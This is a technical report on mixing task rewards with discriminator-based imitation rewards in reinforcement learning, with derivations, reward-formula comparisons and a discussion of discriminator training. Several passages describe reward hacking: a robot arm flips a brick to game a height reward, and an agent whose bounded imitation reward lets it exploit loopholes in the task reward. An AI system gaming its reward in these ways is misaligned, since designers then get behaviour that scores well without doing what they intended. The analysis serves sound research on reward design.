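# Combining task rewards with learned discriminator rewards in reinforcement learning

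## Task rewards, demonstrations and discriminators

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The designer usually writes the reward by hand to score success or progress on a task. A second kind of reward comes from a discriminator, a classifier that learns during training to distinguish the agent's behaviour from examples of behaviour the designer already accepts. Researchers in robotics and character animation often use both at once.

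### A robot arm that stacks blocks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used a physics simulator to train a robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. The robot has nine degrees of freedom, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, for a total of 7.5 seconds.

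At every step the agent observes the state of its world: here the joint angles and velocities, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distance from the fingertips. It then chooses an action, which is a set of nine joint velocities. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action, and learning consists of changing this rule. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return adds up the rewards from the first step onwards and gives later ones less weight:

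return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over random starting positions, random outcomes and the policy's random choices.

### The occupancy measure

Comparing an agent with a demonstrator requires some description of behaviour as a whole. The usual one is the occupancy measure, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a policy's statistical "footprint": where it tends to spend its time, and what it tends to do there. For a state s and an action a,

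ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The sum counts how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and the factor (1 − γ) makes all the values add up to 1. Some definitions omit this factor, which changes only the scale.

The return depends on the policy only through this footprint. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs of state and action, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward R(s, a). The expected return adds these up over t with weights γᵗ. Now swap the order of the two sums, so that each pair comes first and time second. The total weight on a pair is then Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), which is ρ(s, a)/(1 − γ), and so

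expected return = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a).

The return is the average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step on which the bricks are stacked, γ is 0.99 and the episode never ends. A policy that always finishes the stack at step 100 and leaves it alone has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, of its occupancy measure on stacked states, so its return is 0.366/0.01 = 36.6. A policy that finishes at step 50 has 60.5% on stacked states and a return of 60.5. Learning shifts the occupancy measure towards state-action pairs with high rewards, but only within the limits of the physics. For example, every policy must spend some time lifting a brick before it can spend any time with the bricks stacked.

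### Sparse and dense task rewards

The most direct task reward for stacking is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random movement almost never grasps a brick, lifts it, lines it up and releases it within 7.5 seconds. When every episode returns 0, the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another. Popov and colleagues saw no progress on the full task with this reward, though the same kind of reward was enough for each half separately (lifting a brick, and stacking one that was already in the gripper). Sparse rewards are still a problem in many manipulation tasks, where, according to *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a success signal alone either fails to guide the agent or requires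 a prohibitive number of interactions.

A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step. Popov and colleagues moved towards one in stages, each adding a payment to the reward before it:

| Task reward | What the arm learned |
|---|---|
| 1 for stacked bricks | Nothing |
| Plus 0.25 for holding the first brick at least 3 cm above the table | To grasp, very slowly |
| Plus 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick | To grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
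| Plus payments that grow with closeness: up to 0.125 while reaching for the brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 while carrying it to the other | The full task |

The detailed reward worked, but only after several failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In another, the arm held its brick and never stacked it, because the reward for grasping would have stopped before the reward for stacking began. In the best-known failure, the arm turned the brick upside down. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick raised that face. To rule this out, the reward would also have to check that the top face is above the bottom face and that the brick lines up with the one below, and a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

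Researchers call this reward hacking, where the agent scores well on the reward used in training but does badly at what the designer wanted. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest that it is so common because designers write a reward that tracks the goal within the range of behaviour they expect, and training then takes the agent outside that range. Flipping the brick fits this account, because the height of a brick's bottom face is a good measure of whether it is on top of another as long as bricks stay upright.

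Even without an outright loophole, rewards for intermediate progress can change which policy is best. Krakovna and colleagues note that "potential-based" rewards are an exception. Each equals the discounted change in some score of the state, so undoing progress loses about as much reward as making it gained. Most hand-written dense rewards are not potential-based. They also take a long time to write, and Yang and colleagues add that they are specific to one task and tend to fail when the objects or their arrangement change.

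A task reward can also teach an agent to succeed with unnatural or unsafe movements. If the reward depends only on where the bricks end up, a smooth reach and a violent swing score the same. Designers can add terms for symmetry, stability or low effort. In *AMP*, a paper on physically simulated characters, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out that such terms do not suit every behaviour and need careful balancing, perhaps again for each new task. They call designing objectives that lead to natural movement "exceptionally difficult". Natural movement matters for robots partly because it tends to be safe and use little energy.

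### Imitation and its ceiling

Good behaviour is often easier to demonstrate than to score, and demonstrations carry information that a sparse reward lacks. Popov and colleagues had failed to train an arm to stack with only a 1-or-0 reward, but the same reward was enough when they started episodes at states taken from the successful runs of an arm that could already stack. Every training run then produced a reliable policy within a million steps, which took less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

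Imitation learning drops the task reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, together called the expert. Recordings of the expert are called demonstrations. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, the agent learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, just as an image classifier learns to predict labels. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, say this method is often unreliable because errors compound. If a robot arm drifts a centimetre to one side, it reaches a state that no demonstration covers, where the agent predicts the next action less accurately and the arm drifts further.

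Better imitation methods can correct the drift, but if the goal is to match the demonstrations, the best possible result is a perfect match. If the human who recorded them paused for a second before letting go of each brick, a perfect imitator pauses too, and an arm that skips the pause scores worse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation agents are not generally meant to outperform their expert, though they note some methods that add mechanisms for doing so. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the limit as a performance "ceiling" that holds as long as the agent has no true reward or other correcting signal.

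### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the discriminator to imitation learning. Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains an agent on it. They proved that these two steps together amount to looking for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so an agent that matched the expert's exactly would have the expert's policy. GAIL therefore trains the agent to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

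The means came from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained two neural networks against each other. A generator produces samples, for instance images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each of whom improves in response to the other. In GAIL the policy takes the part of the generator, and the samples are pairs of a state and an action. Training is a loop:

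1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the discriminator to give a high probability D to pairs from the demonstrations and a low one to pairs from the policy.
3. Give the policy a reward for each of its own pairs, larger where D is larger, by one of several formulas.
4. Change the policy a little so that it collects more of this reward, and go back to step 1.

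In step 2 the discriminator changes so as to increase

average of log D over the demonstrations + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's own behaviour.

*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) uses the same objective a decade later. In this report, D is the probability that a pair is reference behaviour. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, as Orsini and colleagues warn, so a formula with D in one paper may appear with 1 − D in another.

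Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control problems, with expert policies as demonstrators. On the harder problems, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the hardest, which involved a humanoid moving in three dimensions, it matched the expert every time, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on only one problem, a simple reaching task. Although GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, it used about as much interaction with the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

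### What the best possible discriminator computes

Write p for the density of the reference behaviour at some pair (s, a), meaning the value of the demonstrator's occupancy measure there, and q for the density of the policy's behaviour at the same pair. That pair then contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective. The slope of this expression with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero when p(1 − D) = qD. Solving for D gives

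D* = p / (p + q).

The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the point is a maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the result for generated data, and the same proof applies to states and actions.

Suppose that hovering over the lower brick while gripping the other makes up 6% of the demonstrators' behaviour and 2% of the policy's. The best discriminator's output, D, is then 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75 for hovering. Scraping the brick along the table makes up 1% of the demonstrators' behaviour and 9% of the policy's, so its D is 0.1. The policy therefore gets more reward for hovering, and does more of it. If it overshoots and hovering rises to 12% of its behaviour, D falls to 6/(6 + 12), or one third, although hovering is still just as useful for stacking. D depends on the ratio of the demonstrators' rate to the policy's, so it changes as the policy changes. *On Discovering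 Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) expresses this relationship in log-odds: for the best discriminator, log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p/q), where p is the demonstrators' rate and q is the policy's.

When the two occupancy measures agree everywhere, D is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. In general, the maximum of its objective is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two measures, minus log 4. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are the same. A policy that lowers this maximum therefore brings its occupancy measure closer to the demonstrator's, as measured by the divergence.

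The formula assumes a classifier of unlimited flexibility, fully trained on unlimited data. A real classifier learns from a handful of demonstrations and takes a few training steps between changes to the policy. Zhu and colleagues stress that the untrained agent also keeps visiting states that the expert never did. In those states, p is 0 and D is near 0 no matter how far the agent is from the expert's states, so the reward gives almost no guidance when the agent most needs it. Chirra and colleagues report that many researchers consider the whole family of methods unstable.

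### Two rewards for one agent

GAIL's agent never sees a task reward, so the ceiling on imitation applies to it in full. The remedy is to pay the agent for both things:

total reward = (1 − λ) × task reward + λ × discriminator reward.

The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, where the agent does ordinary reinforcement learning, to 1, where it only imitates. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, used this sum for block stacking and other tasks, and their agents earned higher returns than the human demonstrators. Peng and colleagues use a similar sum for animated characters and call the discriminator's part a style reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the agent with a base policy instead of a set of recordings. The base policy is an existing policy that the designer trusts to behave tolerably.

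The task reward specifies what the agent should achieve, and the discriminator reward defines what acceptable behaviour looks like. The agent maximises only their weighted sum, so it will accept less of either reward if the other increases enough to raise the sum.

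## Turning a discriminator's output into a reward

The weighted sum includes one discriminator reward at every step. The designer chooses which features of the agent's behaviour go into the discriminator, the discriminator turns them into a score, and a formula turns the score into a reward. When there is also a task reward, the size of the discriminator reward matters as well as its direction.

### Four formulas

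A discriminator is usually a small neural network whose last layer outputs a logit x, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts x to a probability, D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Solving for x gives x = log D − log(1 − D), so the logit is the log-odds that a sample is reference behaviour.

Peng and colleagues trained animated characters using a discriminator without the usual sigmoid. It outputs a raw score d and is trained to minimise the squared distance from d to 1 on reference motion and from d to −1 on the agent's motion. They chose this least-squares loss because the sigmoid goes flat when the discriminator is confident, which can hamper the policy's training.

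Four reward formulas are common (logarithms are natural):

| Reward | Sign | Range | Values at D = 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | Divergence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Positive | 0 to ∞ | 0.11, 0.69, 2.30 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | Negative | −∞ to 0 | −2.30, −0.69, −0.11 | One with no common name |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | −∞ to ∞ | −2.20, 0, 2.20 | Reverse Kullback–Leibler |
| max[0, 1 − 0.25(d − 1)²] | Never negative | 0 to 1 | 0, 0.75, 1 (at d = −1, 0, 1) | Pearson χ², for the least-squares loss |

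The reward in the third row is the log-odds, which for the best possible discriminator equal log(p/q), where p is the demonstrator's rate and q the policy's. Averaged over the policy's own behaviour, this reward is Σ q log(p/q), which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy to the demonstrator. An agent that maximises the reward therefore minimises that divergence. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) showed this in a more general setting in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*. They also write GAIL's reward as log D, while Orsini and colleagues and Peng and colleagues write it as −log(1 − D), so the Jensen–Shannon label appears beside both formulas. Chirra and colleagues list log D separately, with an unnamed divergence. For the last row, Peng and colleagues cite a 2017 result from image generation about the loss. They added the offset, scaling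 and clipping that turn the score into a reward.

We can relate the raw score d to D by working out what the best discriminator would output. A pair with rates p and q contributes p(d − 1)² + q(d + 1)² to the least-squares loss. This contribution is smallest at d = (p − q)/(p + q), which equals 2D − 1. Substituting this into the reward gives 1 − (1 − D)². At D = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 the reward is 0.19, 0.75 and 0.99, so the agent gains most by moving away from plainly wrong behaviour and little from the final improvements towards matching the demonstrations. A perfect imitator, whose D is 1/2 everywhere, earns 0.75 per step, below the maximum of 1, whereas the log-odds reward would give it zero.

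### Why the range matters

Suppose the stacking arm receives a task reward of 1 on every step with the bricks stacked, and λ is 0.5. If the discriminator reward is −log(1 − D), a movement with D = 0.9999 receives 9.2 per step before weighting, more than nine times the task reward. If the discriminator reward is log D, a movement with D = 0.0001 receives −9.2. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, which keeps these rewards finite. They can still be large, since a logit of 30 gives a reward of about 30 under −log(1 − D).

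The least-squares reward adds at most λ to any step, whatever happens to the discriminator, and at most λ/(1 − γ) to the whole discounted return. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the return is 50, which the designer can compare with the value of success before training starts. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner, 2025) uses the same formula to train a simulated four-legged robot on motion capture from a dog. It gives imitation a weight of 0.6, so imitation adds at most 0.6 to the reward at each step.

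Because of the bound, any raw score of −1 or below gives a reward of exactly 0, so two movements that score this low get the same reward even if one is much closer to the demonstrations. The formula −log(1 − D) has nearly the same problem at the low end, where D = 0.001 and D = 0.0001 both give almost no reward. Of the formulas with a fixed sign, only log D separates these two values clearly (−6.9 against −9.2), because it is unbounded as D approaches 0.

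Clipping is a cruder way to bound the reward, in which the designer sets a threshold and cuts off any reward beyond it. Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a fifth formula, −x·eˣ, where x is the logit, to reduce the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises an agent mainly for leaving out things the demonstrator does. This reward is about −20 at D = 0.9 and about −455 at D = 0.99. Orsini and colleagues found that it did much worse than the other formulas. Clipping improved it significantly, improved −log(1 − D) slightly, and did not help the others. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses clipping when training a language model, limiting the discriminator reward for each token, a word or piece of a word, to between −β and β.

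### Which formula works best

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. They varied more than 50 design choices at once, because whether a choice helps can depend on the others. With demonstrations from trained agents, the log-odds reward performed best after they corrected for differences in episode length, and log D was only marginally worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) performed best.

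They suspect that the divergences explain the difference. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something the demonstrator never does, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most log 2. The human demonstrators stopped when they judged the task finished, but every agent episode ran for 200 steps, so the agent may have been unable to match them exactly, and an unlimited penalty for the mismatch could do harm. The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, though it better supports their warning that results from synthetic demonstrations may not carry over to human ones.

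*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) is a smaller study that compared more reward formulas. It tested eight on six control tasks, with returns scaled so that an expert scores about 1. The formula −log(1 − D) scored between 0.91 and 1.10 on every task. Three bounded alternatives (D itself, its square and its square root) did about as well, so bounding the reward did not hurt performance on these tasks. The log-odds scored roughly zero on three tasks, and log D did so on four. These failures probably have more to do with the reward's sign than its shape, since an agent that loses reward at every step can gain by ending the episode early.

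Chirra and colleagues took people out of the choice. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose and recombine reward formulas, trained an agent with each of 200 candidates on a simplified *Space Invaders*, and kept those whose agents came closest to the expert's behaviour. The winner was

reward = 0.5 × D × [tanh(x) + 1],

which simplifies to D³/(D² + (1 − D)²). It stays between 0 and 1, and pays 0.001, 0.25 and 0.89 at D = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Compared with −log(1 − D), it raised returns on that game by 12.5%. It also did better on two other small games and, on average, on a set of simulated robots, though the log-odds had a slightly higher median there.

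Their explanation is that −log(1 − D) still gives some reward for near-random behaviour, which adds noise, while the new formula gives almost none until the agent is moderately good. The new formula corresponds to no known divergence, so it lacks the usual theoretical guarantees. Its advantage also depended on how they regularised the discriminator (constrained it to stop it fitting its training data too closely). It did better than −log(1 − D) under three of five settings, and worse when there was no regulariser.

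### What the discriminator sees

No reward formula can fix a discriminator that relies on irrelevant details. The discriminator can improve its training objective by using any difference between the two sets of samples, relevant or not. If an irrelevant detail separates them perfectly, D is near 0 for everything the agent does, good or bad, and the reward no longer depends on the agent's behaviour.

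Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. An agent with an ordinary discriminator reward could learn to lift a red block, but with two irrelevant blocks on the table, it scored about 30 out of 200. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It gave these demonstrations scores close to 1 but classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's work. The agent did much better when its training episodes started from the demonstrators' block positions, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell them apart.

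The problem gets worse as the agent improves. Early in training, the agent's clumsy movement makes it easy for the discriminator to recognise. Once the agent moves like the demonstrator, only irrelevant clues are left, and the discriminator increasingly learns to use them. Ordinary regularisation does not fully solve this, because the discriminator needs block positions to judge lifting.

Żołna and colleagues address this problem using the first ten frames of each episode, when neither the person nor the agent has done anything yet. If the discriminator can tell the person's frames from the agent's at this stage, it must be using irrelevant detail, so they reverse its training objective on these frames whenever it does at least as well as chance. This change raised the score with the extra blocks to about 180.

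A discriminator may also be able to tell the agent from the expert by their actions. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a robotic version of the tabletop game Klask, in which players use magnets to move pegs and hit a ball. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, but the agent could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. When they varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator's output D rose steadily as the two got closer, as it should, but only from 0.50 to 0.52. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, moving all the way to the ball raised the reward per step by only about 0.05. They suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two players by the size of their commands alone, but do not claim that this caused the agent's poor play. The discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% is hard to reconcile with this suggestion,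 since command size would allow almost perfect separation, but they also froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate on the agent's samples, which may have kept its accuracy low.

Designers often choose the discriminator's inputs by hand. Peng and colleagues give their discriminator two consecutive states and no actions, since motion capture does not record the forces an actor's muscles produce. From each state they extract the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and velocities of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. They leave out all information about the task, so the discriminator cannot use the character's target to distinguish its motion from the recorded motion. Leaving out inputs can also cause failures. Without joint velocities, a character that was supposed to learn a roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground.

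Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only states did almost as well as those given states and actions, and that leaving out the actions worked better with human demonstrations. More recent work also adjusts the inputs. *ADP* (2026), on humanoid walking, uses windows of several time steps instead of single transitions. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), on language models, gives the discriminator features extracted from a response instead of the raw text, and trains it only on model responses that an automatic checker has accepted. Otherwise the discriminator could succeed by spotting wrong answers, which the checker already does.

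### Gradient penalties and replay buffers

Even with sensible inputs, a discriminator can become too good at telling the agent's movements from the demonstrations early in training, which *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls saturation. To measure how fast this can happen, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, used Peng and colleagues' method to train a simulated humanoid to walk, froze the policy at several points and retrained the discriminator against it. Within 75 training iterations, the discriminator was 100% accurate and its output on the agent's movements had dropped to zero.

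A gradient penalty makes the discriminator's judgement more gradual. The gradient of the score with respect to the inputs measures how sharply the score changes when, say, a knee bends slightly more. Peng and colleagues add

(w/2) × average squared length of the gradient, over the reference data

to the discriminator's loss, with w = 10. Steep changes near the reference motion become expensive, so a movement that is slightly off gets a slightly lower reward instead of none. They removed the main components of their system one at a time, and this one mattered most. Without it, performance swung widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws.

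Orsini and colleagues found that dropout and weight decay, two standard tools for preventing overfitting, did about as well as the gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steep each layer of the network can be, did slightly better overall. The four easiest tasks needed no regulariser, and human demonstrations needed more regularisation than synthetic ones. However, in Chirra and colleagues' tests on three small games, spectral normalisation was the worst option for −log(1 − D), with an average score of 0.32 against 0.85 for no regularisation.

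Smoothing the discriminator can also make results worse. *DecompGAIL* (2025) found that gradient penalties in simulated traffic modestly improved a standard method but reduced the overall realism of the paper's own method. There is a sharp distinction between a car that has hit another or left the road and one that has not, and a gradient penalty blurs it by discouraging sharp changes in the discriminator's output.

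The replay buffer stores the agent's behaviour from earlier rounds of training, and the discriminator learns from a sample of the whole buffer, not just the latest batch. Peng and colleagues use it to stop the discriminator from overfitting to that batch, and Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers worked best. *Right in the Right Way* mixes old and new responses for a related reason. If the discriminator stops detecting old mistakes, the agent can return to them, and the cycle can repeat. However, the buffer changes what D measures, because q is now an average over past policies and no longer describes the current one.

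The discriminator can be trained too much or too little between policy updates. When it had no regulariser inside its network, Orsini and colleagues got the best results with a discriminator learning rate over a hundred times lower than the agent's. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes several discriminator steps per policy update, on the grounds that an undertrained discriminator gives a noisy reward that the policy can exploit.

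### A reward that keeps moving

A hand-written task reward gives the same movement the same value throughout training, but a discriminator reward does not, because D shifts as the policy changes. After each update, the agent may also reach states that are in neither the demonstrations nor its own past behaviour, where the discriminator's output is close to arbitrary. Diwan and colleagues found that rewards varied widely even when they froze the policy and kept training only the discriminator. As they had expected, the rewards varied less when the policy had trained for longer beforehand, since its movements then overlapped more with the reference.

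The discriminator's share of the weighted sum changes during training even when λ is constant. With the least-squares formula, the discriminator reward rises from about 0 to 0.75 per step as the agent's behavior goes from easy to tell apart from the demonstrations to matching them. The curve of discriminator reward over training is also hard to interpret, because a drop may mean that the agent has got worse or that the discriminator has improved.

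One response is to learn the reward in advance and freeze it. *FMP* (2026), on humanoid robots, notes that a discriminator has to train alongside each new policy, with the whole motion dataset at hand, while a frozen model can serve many policies. Diwan and colleagues trained such a model on demonstrations alone, to score how close a movement is to the data. Compared with Peng and colleagues' method on six movements, its average pose error was the same for walking, slightly lower for running and higher for the other four. The fixed reward thus removed the instability they had measured without clearly improving imitation. They say it is unclear why the adversarial methods work as well as they do, and suggest that the constant change in the discriminator's inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming perfect.

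## What an agent maximises when the two rewards are added

An agent trained on the weighted sum of the two rewards compromises between the task and imitation. The formula for the discriminator reward determines the compromise, and for the log-odds reward a short calculation gives it exactly.

### A penalty for distance from the demonstrator

Dividing a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best, so divide the weighted sum by 1 − λ. The agent then maximises the average, over its own behaviour, of

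r + c × discriminator reward,

where r is the task reward and c = λ/(1 − λ). With the best possible discriminator, the log-odds reward log(p/q) averages to minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy (with rates q) to the demonstrator (with rates p), so the objective becomes

average task reward − c × KL(policy, demonstrator).

The combined reward penalises the agent for behaving differently from the demonstrator, and the coefficient c sets how much task reward the agent will give up to reduce the divergence by one unit.

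Other formulas for the discriminator reward give other distances. *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations* (Kang, Jie and Feng, 2018) starts from the task return minus a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence and derives the matching reward, which is r − c × log(1 − D) in this report's notation.

The discriminator reward depends on q, but the agent treats it as fixed during each update. For small updates this makes no difference. If the policy's rates change by small amounts δ, the average of log(p/q) changes by Σ δ log(p/q) − Σ δ. Because the rates always add up to 1, Σ δ is zero, so the change equals the one the agent would compute with a fixed reward. Each small step therefore improves the penalised objective, as long as the discriminator is retrained to match the new policy before the next step.

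The result also requires a discriminator that can represent any function. *f-IRL* (2020) shows that the result fails for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the log-odds reward but builds its discriminator around a reward function meant to stay fixed as the policy changes. To match the best possible discriminator, that function would have to depend on the current policy.

### One decision between two behaviours

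Suppose the agent makes a single decision. Behaviour A makes up 90% of the demonstrations and has a task reward of 0. Behaviour B makes up the other 10% and has a task reward of 1. The agent chooses how often to do each, and its objective is

Σ q r − c Σ q log(q/p).

Raising q slightly for one behaviour changes the objective at a rate of r − c log(q/p) − c. At the best mix, this rate is the same for A and B, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one to the other. So r − c log(q/p) equals the same constant for both, and solving for q gives

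q ∝ p × exp(r/c).

The policy is the demonstrator's, reweighted by the exponential of the task reward, which statisticians call exponential tilting. The demonstrator's odds of B to A are 1 to 9, and tilting multiplies them by exp(1/c):

| c | λ | Odds of B multiplied by | B's share of the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 148 | 94% |

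Only the ratio r/c matters, so doubling every task reward has the same effect as halving c. The agent's behaviour also changes sharply with c, because c sits inside an exponential. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.2 turns an agent that does B slightly less than half the time into one that almost always does B.

An agent that does only B has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, so its penalty is 2.3c. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the demonstrator's behaviour instead of the agent's, would be infinite here because the agent never does A. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that many people prefer the reverse KL divergence, which is used here, because the forward one can lead to dangerous behaviour.

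If a behaviour never appears in the demonstrations, p is 0, and q stays at 0 for every value of c and every task reward. A tiny but nonzero p can give a very different result. If a third behaviour has a task reward of 10 and makes up one in a million demonstrations, it takes up about 99.7% of the agent's behaviour at c = 0.5, compared with none if it never appears. A real discriminator, trained on perhaps a hundred demonstrations, has no examples of the behaviour in either case, so its output depends on how the network extrapolates. Its logit is also finite, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, which is 10c for a logit of −10.

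Tasks with many steps are harder to analyse because the agent cannot choose its occupancy measure freely. The tilting formula still holds if the divergence compares whole episodes and the environment is deterministic. The probability of an episode is then proportional to the demonstrator's probability of producing it, times exp(total task reward/c). Small differences in reward add up over an episode. At c = 1, an extra reward of 0.1 per step for 50 steps multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148.

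### Where the discriminator settles

Pure imitation training ideally ends with D = 1/2 everywhere, but training with an added task reward generally does not. At c = 0.5, the agent in the example does A 55% of the time and B 45%. The best discriminator then outputs D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.55) = 0.62 for A and D = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 0.18 for B. Their log-odds are 0.49 and −1.51, so the total reward is 0 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.25 for A and 1 − 0.5 × 1.51 = 0.25 for B. Because both behaviours have the same total reward, the agent has no reason to change the mix.

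In general, the discriminator's log-odds settle at a constant minus r/c, so the behaviours with the highest task reward look least like the demonstrator's. In the example, a discriminator that guesses "demonstrator" for A and "agent" for B is right 68% of the time when it sees equal numbers of samples from the demonstrator and the agent. Accuracy this far above chance is expected here even when the agent is fully trained, whereas in pure imitation it would mean that the agent still had something to learn.

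### The price of leaving the demonstrations

If the discriminator reward lies between 0 and 1 and has weight c, the agent can lose at most c per step by departing from the reference. A behaviour that gains more than c per step in task reward therefore increases the total reward, however little it resembles the reference.

Suppose the demonstrator always does A, with a task reward of 0, and the agent could instead do C, which appears in no demonstration and has a task reward of r. The best discriminator gives C a D of 0. With the least-squares reward from character animation, C therefore receives nothing from the discriminator. A receives 0.75c when the agent does nothing else, rising towards c as the agent abandons it. The agent sticks to A if r is below 0.75c, mixes the two if r is between 0.75c and c, and does only C if r is above c. The same reasoning gives C's share for other formulas:

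| Discriminator reward | r = 0.5c | r = 0.9c | r = 2c | r = 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −log(1 − D) | 0% | 31% | 84% | 99% |
| Least-squares, between 0 and 1 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 100% |

With −log(1 − D), the agent never gives up A entirely, because the reward for A grows without limit as A becomes rare. In practice, the result differs little from that of the least-squares reward once r is several times c. Of these rewards, only the log-odds reward keeps the agent away from C however large the task reward for C is, and only with an ideal discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues base a guarantee against reward hacking on another distance, the chi-squared divergence.

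Knowing the most reward an agent can lose by not imitating the demonstrations helps in choosing the weights. For the four-legged robot trained by Lessa and colleagues, imitation adds at most 0.6 per step. The task reward is higher when the robot moves forward at a commanded speed, and it includes penalties for sideways drift, fast body rotation and exceeding position limits. If a gait raised the weighted task reward by more than 0.6 per step, the robot would get a higher total reward by using it, even if it looked nothing like a dog's. That is desirable when the demonstrations are poor, but the robot would also gain by exploiting a loophole in the task reward that added more than 0.6 per step.

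### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based rewards, unlike most additions, never change the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that guide an agent during learning, a practice called reward shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, the discounted sum of these additions is

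γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …

All the potential terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is bounded and any episode that ends does so in a state with zero potential. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the remaining term changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

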